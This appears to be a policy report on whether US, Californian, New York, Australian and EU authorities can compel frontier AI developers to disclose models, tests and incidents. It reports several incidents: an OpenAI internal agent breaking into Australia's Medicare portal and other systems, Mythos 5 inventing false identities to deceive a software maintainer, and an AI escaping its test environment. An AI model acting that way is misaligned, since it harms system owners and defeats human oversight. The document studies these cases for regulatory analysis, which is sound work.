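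The order adds that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. Officials can't use the order as the legal basis for a licensing scheme, but Congress can still pass one, so Tech Policy Press slightly overstates the effect when it reads this as forbidding the FDA approach. Agencies also keep whatever powers other laws give them, and the Commerce Department used one of these ten days after the order.

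The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to join, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short to find the risks. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built their models, what data they used and what their own tests found. The scheme could therefore give officials a lot of information, at least about companies that want to be on good terms with the government.

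### The framework that the public can't read

The administration finished the details of the framework in August and decided not to publish them. Outsiders know about them mainly from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the framework would limit employees' access to the model and require secure storage and detailed logs of who had used it. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

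The technical threshold for coverage is classified, and officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A company may therefore have to ask the government whether the scheme applies to its model. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting still agreed to the arrangement.

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Officials can test an open-weight model after release, but by then the last chance to prevent misuse has passed. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. That makes the tests more realistic but leaves out earlier versions the developer's staff were already using.

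In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the NSA director's double role of setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would cost relatively little because these centres already have secure facilities and government contracts. They would make the scheme more credible, but neither would oblige a developer to hand over a model.

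In October, the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must report security incidents. A White House task force can't create a legal duty by announcing it. That requires a statute, or a regulation that an agency has made under one. Companies may comply anyway, because they have seen what the government can do to them by other means.

### The export letter of 12 June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send such a letter without first writing an industry-wide rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Under export law, showing controlled technology to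 a foreigner inside the US can count as an export.

Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department later authorised release to specific trusted partners. Export controls are much stronger than any power CAISI has, and deliberately violating them can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

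The letter's legal basis is less certain than its effect. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the government's authority "plausible" but the facts murky. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government hadn't published the letter. The public therefore knew its contents mostly from the company it targeted.

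Export controls aren't designed to compel disclosure, but the department could ask a company what a model can do before granting a licence, and might require tests as a condition. Officials would receive this information privately. The department could use this power only on companies that want foreign customers or employ foreign researchers, though every leading American developer does both.

| Question | 2023 order (revoked) | 2026 voluntary framework | Export controls |
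|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand? | Commerce Department | Nobody; the government can only ask | Commerce Department |
| What? | Training plans, security measures and results of safety tests | Access to covered closed models | A licence application, with information to support it |
| From whom? | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developers that choose to take part | Any company that the department notifies |
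| At what moment? | During and before training; quarterly under the draft rule | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before a foreign person gets access |
| With what penalty? | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal | None | No licence; fines and prison for deliberate violations |

### What California requires

Of the American disclosure laws described here, only California's, usually called SB 53, was in force when 2026 began. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenues above $500 million, including those of their affiliates.

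A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover the security of model weights and the company's decisions about using models internally. Developers must review it every year and publish any important change within 30 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares these duties with those in other states and in Congress.

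Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Most leading developers were already publishing roughly this information in system cards, but a company that stopped would now be breaking the law. California doesn't require companies to hire outside evaluators, so a large developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

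Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that covers unreleased models. But the state receives only the company's own summary, without access to the model, and the office has no equivalent of UK AISI's hundred technical specialists.

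Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and the state exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary of those reports each year.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small amount for a company with billions in revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may be the attorney general's best chance of learning that a company isn't following its published framework.

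SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer writes that framework, so vague wording can protect the developer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. No penalty under the law is publicly known as of early December 2026.

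### What New York will require

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The March 2026 amendments removed the ban, cut the fines and brought most of the text into line with California's law.

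Some differences remain. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and is used to questioning large companies. Large developers must also keep a current filing with the state about their ownership and business. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

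| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand? | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | Office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports; attorney general enforces |
| What? | Published framework and transparency reports; confidential incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Much the same published documents; incident reports; filings on ownership |
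| From whom? | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Much the same companies |
| At what moment? | Transparency report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Transparency report by release; incidents within 72 hours |
| With what penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
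| In force? | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in spring 2026, and it was awaiting the governor's signature that June. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the bill would require large developers to undergo audits by independent third parties, which neither California nor New York requires. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company had followed its framework, which a reader of the published version can't do.

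### Would the state laws have covered the incidents of 2026?

OpenAI probably had no duty in California to report that its agent took information from Australia's Medicare portal. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a developer losing control of a model, but only if that causes death or bodily injury, and the agent didn't physically hurt anyone. If the duty had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the incident, much less time than it took to tell Australia.

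The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring or control, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In UK AISI's July accident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created false identities to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project. The maintainer didn't work for Anthropic, so that case doesn't clearly fit either.

Without a narrow definition, developers might have to report every time an agent ignored an instruction, and officials could miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones. But if developers only have to report after someone is hurt, investigators lose the chance to learn from near misses before harm occurs. Aviation regulators have long collected near-miss reports for this reason.

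### CAISI's part in the state laws

CAISI has no role in enforcing SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and it does not receive incident reports under either law. A developer might mention a CAISI test in its California transparency report when it describes how outside evaluators were involved.

CAISI could gain an indirect role. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict, whether it comes from a law or a guidance document. If CAISI wrote a standard that the office accepted, developers could follow it to meet California's reporting requirement. CAISI has already published practices for handling incidents, but developers have no federal duty to report under them.

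### Bills that would create a federal duty

Several proposals in Congress differ over whether CAISI would gain any authority. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would write CAISI into law and require large developers to hire private auditors, called independent verification organisations, which CAISI would license.

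Under the draft, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, developers would have to report critical incidents to CAISI, and CAISI's director could order an extra audit after an incident or a major change to a model. Auditors would have a right to unredacted material, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. CAISI would have powers of its own for the first time, though it would learn about models mostly from auditors rather than by testing them itself. The draft's separate programme for testing models is voluntary.

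The sponsors then turned the part about frontier models into a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), and introduced it on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three sponsors from each party. One of them, Erin Houchin, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

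The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size, measured over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus assessments by a licensed verification organisation |

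Counting spending as well as revenue is sensible, because a start-up can spend billions on a dangerous model before it earns much. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, although the developer pays for the audit.

The verification organisations would have a harder job than the auditors, because they would have to judge whether a company's framework is good enough, not just whether the company followed it. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody yet knows how to estimate very precisely the chance that a model will contribute to a disaster, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions. The bill would at least require someone other than the developer to make the assessment.

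The bill also defines a critical incident more broadly than California does. Loss of control of a frontier model would count even if nobody was hurt, as would unauthorised access to its weights. The Medicare breach might therefore qualify, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the organisations. This official could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by regulation but could not lower them. This limit would protect small companies from gradual expansion of the rules, but it could also become a serious weakness. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model might one day fall below 10^26 operations, and Congress would have to amend the Act to cover it.

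The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The government could then stop a dangerous model without having to argue that its foreign users are the problem.

Senate negotiators were working on a different draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Other senators want compulsory testing. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar companies from releasing an advanced model unless they had taken part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which has nuclear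 weapons laboratories. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Of all these proposals, this bill comes closest to the FDA's power over medicines.

| Proposal | Effect on disclosure | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| House Science Committee's CAISI bill | Gives CAISI a basis in law but no right to demand models | Committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Reports and audits, with CAISI in charge of much of the system | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
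| FRONTIER Act | Published frameworks, audits and incident reports | Sent to two House committees on 23 July 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care bill | Not settled; government could block unsafe models | Draft under negotiation in September 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory federal testing before release | Introduced in September 2025 |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no movement on the FRONTIER Act in the weeks after its introduction. On 16 September Trahan and Don Beyer, another Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

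### Attempts to override the states

Developers complain that they may soon face fifty sets of rules, and both the administration and many members of Congress want one national standard. The first attempt to override the states would have blocked their rules without replacing them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, but that July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

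In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). That law concerns unfair decisions about people, such as job applicants, so a win for xAI wouldn't necessarily endanger SB 53. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. A court would have to find the law unconstitutional or in conflict with federal law, or Congress would have to override it.

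Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would override state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, bring much of their content into federal law. Roll Call (2026) reported that Trahan had drawn significant criticism over earlier plans for an override. The override would cover only laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, not how people use them, so a state could still regulate a chatbot offered to children. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the greatest effect on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It also warns that development and use are difficult to separate, since a law about how companies offer a chatbot may require them to change how they train it.

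According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would likewise override state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk, but preserve state laws on consumer protection and minors. People who want disclosure could benefit overall, since they would lose laws in a few states but gain audits that apply nationwide. However, developers would have a year after the Act passed to publish their frameworks, so if the override took effect immediately, they could have no state or federal duty to publish them during that year.

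### Purchasing and other levers

The federal government can ask for information as a condition of buying AI. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain basic documents, including a model or system card and an acceptable use policy, from the companies that sell them language models. CAISI also helps the General Services Administration evaluate AI before agencies buy it. The Congressional Research Service reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum calls for AI systems in military and intelligence agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An agency could hardly judge whether a system meets that standard without testing it or seeing the developer's tests.

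A large customer, such as a government agency, can negotiate for more information than the public gets, but the developer can refuse and give up the sale. The agency will also ask mostly about the product it is buying, not about experimental models the developer's staff use internally. What the developer discloses usually stays between it and the agency.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has a broader power: under section 6(b) of its founding Act, it can order companies to answer detailed questions about their business even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. It could put similar questions to frontier developers about loss of control or cyber-attacks, and could ask a court to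 enforce the order. The commission would have to keep trade secrets confidential, and it can't use section 6(b) to force a company to change its model or delay a release. Its studies also tend to take years, long enough for developers to release several generations of frontier models.

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony, and people who sue a developer can ask a judge for papers relevant to their case. Publicly traded companies must tell investors about risks that could significantly affect the business. They might have to disclose a serious AI accident because of the lawsuits that would follow, but they often wouldn't have to disclose a worrying result in a laboratory test.

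## Can anyone in Australia compel an AI developer to disclose?

As of early December 2026, no Australian authority can order a developer to hand over a frontier model for safety testing. No law clearly requires a developer to report that its AI agent has broken into someone else's computer system, as OpenAI's did in June. Three regulators can demand information from AI companies, but for narrower purposes. The government has promised much broader duties, which it plans to put into law in early 2027.

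### The mandatory guardrails of 2024

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then industry minister, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for companies that develop or use high-risk AI. Under the proposal, advanced general-purpose models would count as high-risk because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them.

Half of the guardrails dealt with testing or transparency. A developer would have had to test a model before release and monitor it afterwards. It would also have had to tell people when they were dealing with AI, give other companies in the supply chain information about its data and models, and keep records that outsiders could use to check its compliance. It would have needed a "conformity assessment", a formal check against the guardrails. The government left open whether the developer, a private assessor or a regulator would carry it out.

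A developer that assessed itself might have produced little more than a system card, though one required by law. Australia had no safety institute at the time, and the proposal did not give government testers the right to examine models.

The government also asked whether people wanted it to amend existing laws one field at a time, pass a framework law to coordinate those amendments, or write a new AI Act for the whole economy. The new Act was the option most likely to create a national AI regulator.

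### Why ministers relied on existing law

Husic left the ministry after the May 2025 election, and Tim Ayres replaced him. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had identified any gaps in existing law. It thought AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and wanted ministers to treat new AI-specific rules as a last resort.

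Ministers largely took that advice in the National AI Plan of December 2025. Its safety chapter doesn't mention the guardrails. It describes Australia's existing laws as strong and "largely technology-neutral", and defends relying on them as a flexible approach that uses what regulators already know. The plan offers companies voluntary guidance with six recommended practices.

The plan's best evidence was a Treasury review, which found that Australians have the same consumer protection when they buy AI products as when they buy anything else. That finding is reassuring for someone who buys faulty software, but much less relevant to a model still in training, because no consumer has bought it. OpenAI's agent was an internal system of this kind when it got into the Medicare portal six months later.

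### An institute without an Act

Ministers created the Australian AISI through an announcement, which Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records as an executive decision. Like UK AISI, the institute is legally part of its department, so a minister could merge or close it without Parliament's approval.

An Australian government can pay for research and sign agreements without a statute, but it generally needs one to make a company hand over documents or software. The law firm Bird & Bird told clients in *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute* that the announcement alone created no immediate obligations. The firm expected stronger pressure on companies to give regulators and the institute access to safety information and, in some cases, to models. A year later, the institute still works with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding, according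 to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

A developer that declined to supply an unreleased model for the institute's tests would be breaking no law.

### What three regulators can demand

The eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the Online Safety Act 2021, has the power most relevant to public transparency. The commissioner can order an online service to report on how it is meeting government expectations about users' safety, which have covered generative AI since 2024. The commissioner can't fine a company for falling short of the expectations, but can seek penalties if it refuses to report on them. In October 2025 the commissioner ordered four makers of AI companion chatbots to report, and said the maximum penalty for not complying was A$825,000 a day.

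The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces the Privacy Act 1988. During an investigation it can make a company answer questions and produce documents, for example about the personal data in a model's training set. The maximum penalty for a company that refuses is only about A$100,000, while a serious breach of privacy can cost A$50 million or more. Enforcement abroad has also been difficult. In 2021 the office ordered Clearview AI, the company Britain later fined, to delete its images of Australians. In August 2024 a later commissioner decided not to take further action, though it was unclear whether Clearview had obeyed.

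A new privacy duty starts on 10 December 2026. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) explains that an organisation must say in its privacy policy if it has arranged for a computer program to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty applies even if a person reviews the program's output. A bank that uses a model to assess loans will have to say so in its privacy policy. The duty falls on the bank because the bank makes the decisions, so the public will learn where companies use AI but not how the developer tested the model.

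The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can compel documents, written answers and testimony when it suspects a breach of competition or consumer law, and refusing is a crime. In October 2025 it sued Microsoft for allegedly hiding from about 2.7 million customers that they could keep a cheaper subscription without the Copilot AI assistant. The ACCC could demand Microsoft's internal emails about the price but, like Britain's CMA, would struggle to justify questions about dangers unrelated to the suspected breach.

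Consumer law requires a supplier to tell the government within two days of learning that a consumer product has been associated with a death or serious injury. The law counts computer software as goods, but a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers may count as a service and fall outside the rule.

### How eSafety got figures on Gemini

In March 2024 the eSafety Commissioner sent reporting notices to six technology companies, including Google, about terrorist and violent extremist material. Some of the questions to Google were about Gemini, its AI model. Google had to say how many complaints it had received about Gemini's output and what it did to detect illegal material.

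Google answered, and the commissioner published the results in March 2025. Between April 2023 and February 2024, users around the world had sent Google 258 reports of suspected terrorist or extremist material made with Gemini, and 86 of suspected child abuse material. Google was checking for child abuse images by hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, but it was not using this method for terrorist material made with Gemini.

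The notice made public information that Google, a leading developer, had not published about its main AI product. The gap in Google's detection was probably more useful to know about than the number of user complaints, some of which may have been mistaken.

But the process was slow. The newest figures were a year old when the commissioner published them, and AI companies release several models in a year. Another recipient, the messaging service Telegram, answered about five months late. The commissioner fined it A$957,780, and Telegram said it would appeal.

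The commissioner also received only answers to questions. A reporting notice doesn't give her staff a version of the model to test, so they couldn't have measured for themselves how easily someone could misuse Gemini.

### How Australia learned about the Medicare breach

The breach by OpenAI's agent happened early on 19 June 2026 in Canberra (18 June in the US) and became public in September. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and texts to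 reconstruct what followed.

| Date in Canberra | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability is real | 88 |
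| 19 September | By now the prime minister's office and the Australian AISI know | 92 |

The government learned of the breach from OpenAI, which had found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tips from the public. It said the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords.

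Services Australia could check the vulnerability itself, but OpenAI held the record of what the agent had been asked to do and how it did it. The company offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. The Guardian later reported that the agent had also accessed three other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

OpenAI said in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that the breaches happened during internal training and evaluation. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman did not attend, Pearlman reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The Australian Parliament, like the House of Commons, has no practical way to force an executive to come from California.

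Parliament got the emails from the government instead. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled them on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They are a good record of what OpenAI told officials, but they don't include what its staff told each other between 12 August and 10 September.

### Did any law require OpenAI to report it?

Probably no one in Australia can compel an AI developer to disclose. Australia has several laws on reporting cyber incidents, but they were written for organisations that suffer an attack. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must report unauthorised access to personal information it holds if serious harm is likely. Services Australia held the information in the portal, so this duty could not have applied to OpenAI. The agent also does not seem to have reached personal information. Operators of critical infrastructure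 must report serious attacks on their own systems within 12 hours. A business that pays a ransom to hackers must report the payment within 72 hours.

These rules work badly when the attacking AI's developer knows about the attack but the victim doesn't. After the breach, PM&C, the prime minister's department, found in its rapid review that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were both inadequate. It recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.

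A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to report it. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a law requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have informed Australia by 15 August, still 57 days after the event. For the government to learn sooner, developers would also need to monitor their agents while they run.

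The criminal law was not much help either. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, and Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, says OpenAI will face no criminal penalty. A person commits the main federal hacking offence only if they intentionally cause access to restricted data, knowing that they have no authority to do so. An AI agent can't be a defendant, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that OpenAI intended a break-in it discovered weeks later.

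PM&C therefore suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. A developer would probably want to show a court its tests and monitoring records in its defence, so the offence could lead developers to disclose information after an accident even without a separate duty to publish.

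The government might have tried one existing power. The Cyber Security Act 2024 created a Cyber Incident Review Board, which can examine serious or novel incidents and require documents from companies that have refused a request for them. The government instead ordered a review by its own officials. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* of 24 September listed areas that included reporting duties, the obligations of AI companies, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. The Australian AISI helped with the review, so it had a part in advising on the law, although it couldn't enforce any.

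### From data centres to frontier models

The Office of AI, which is coordinating the planned AI standards, began work in the prime minister's department on 15 July 2026. The scope of the standards has changed twice since then.

Australia's mandatory AI standards were at first mostly about data centres. When Albanese announced the office at the University of Sydney, he proposed that large data centres should put as much power into the electricity grid as they use, and meet limits on energy and water. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) notes that he left copyright reform unresolved but signalled that artists and writers should keep control over the use of their work in training. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also tasks the office with enabling AI training in Australia. The department's description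 of the office doesn't mention testing models.

The September consultation paper added frontier safety. According to Neely, it covers data centres of 30 megawatts or more and sets safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training frontier AI. In October, International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) also listed frontier model safety among the consultation's subjects. But conditions that applied only to training in Australia would have little effect, and would not have covered OpenAI's agent, because the leading developers train their models elsewhere.

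On 10 November Albanese announced duties that would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six. Companies would have to maintain security at every stage of development and deployment, manage serious risks, report incidents to the government, allow independent assessment of their models, publish and maintain safety frameworks, and respond to new rules as the technology changes.

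The plan therefore covers both testing and disclosure. Its incident reports and published frameworks resemble what California already requires. Compulsory independent assessment goes further than any US state law in force. If the assessor is a government body, it also goes much further than the 2024 guardrails.

Officials said the Australian AISI would assess AI models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The institute would still have no power of its own, but a new regulator seems intended to penalise developers that refuse to let it test their models.

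### Where the plan stands

None of this is law yet. Ministers have only announced the regulator, although So writes that the government "has established" it. They have accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but the main ones ask them only to "consider" or "explore" changes. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

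The five questions show how much the planned standard would add to the best power Australia has now.

| Question | eSafety reporting notice (in force) | Planned AI standard, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may demand? | eSafety Commissioner | A new AI safety regulator, with the Australian AISI as assessor |
| What? | A report on how the service protects its users | Access for independent assessment, incident reports and published safety frameworks |
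| From whom? | Online services available in Australia | Frontier companies that want to operate in Australia |
| At what moment? | When the commissioner asks | "Rapidly" after an incident; undecided for assessments |
| With what penalty? | Up to A$825,000 a day, by the commissioner's 2025 figure | "Significant", but the government has not set an amount |

The timing of assessments may be the most important gap. Assessing models before release would give the Australian AISI pre-release access, which UK AISI gets only when a developer agrees. Assessments would add much less after release, because the models would already be on sale.

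The law will also have to say whether incident reporting covers a model the developer has never offered in Australia. The Medicare agent was not a public product. When a journalist asked Albanese whether the June breach would have violated the planned law, he didn't answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny. If the reporting duty covers only products on sale in Australia, OpenAI could have the same accident again without being legally required to report it.

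PM&C also wanted companies to feel safe reporting near misses. It suggested protections like those Australia already gives businesses that tell the government about cyber-attacks. Officials can use that information to respond, but regulators generally can't use it to punish the business. With similar protection, an AI developer might admit a mistake sooner. Parliament would have to write the protection carefully, because a company could otherwise report an incident mainly to keep the evidence away from the new regulator.

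Enforcement will depend on how much a developer has to lose in Australia. PM&C recommended encouraging frontier companies to set up research, training and safety work there, partly to increase the government's leverage over them. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, went further, claiming that the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain. That is probably too strong, since a company with many Australian customers would care about losing them even if it trained nothing in the country.

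The institute would also need more people. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find qualified people to test models and investigate incidents. The institute's budget is due to fall in 2027–28, just when the new law might start requiring every frontier model on the Australian market to be sent to it.

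## Would a power to compel produce more transparency, and at what cost?

A power to compel would probably give governments more information about frontier models, though the public might see little of it. It could also delay releases, make leaks more likely and leave developers less willing to volunteer information the law doesn't require. British ministers and their critics argued about these risks in December 2026. The European Union had already given its AI Office such powers by then.

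### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure its weights and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

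Article 91 of the Act lets the Office demand the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it test a model itself if that information doesn't settle whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can ask for access through a programming interface or for the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Unlike UK AISI, which tests models routinely with developers' permission, the Office can test without permission, but only for one of these two reasons.

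The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or giving misleading answers. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to judge the powers by their results. Under the Digital Services Act, a similar EU law on online platforms, the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. An AI developer can release several generations of models in that much time.

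Most of what the EU's AI Office receives stays confidential. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice under which they send the Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. Meta refused to sign. The EU AI Act does require developers to publish a summary of the material they used to train a model. This helps writers who suspect a company of using their books, but it doesn't show whether the model can attack a computer network.

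The Act also applies mainly to models that a developer places on the EU market, so it may not cover a system that only the developer's own staff use, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

### Two calls for independent testing

On 13 July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies data and AI, proposed a dedicated UK regulator for AI developers. The regulator would be able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group praised UK AISI's technical ability but argued that AISI relies on companies' cooperation and has no link to regulatory action, which leaves a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it.

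Compulsory access would help when a developer doesn't want its model tested, and conditions on release would help when the test results are bad. UK AISI can't impose either, as the blogger oliritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

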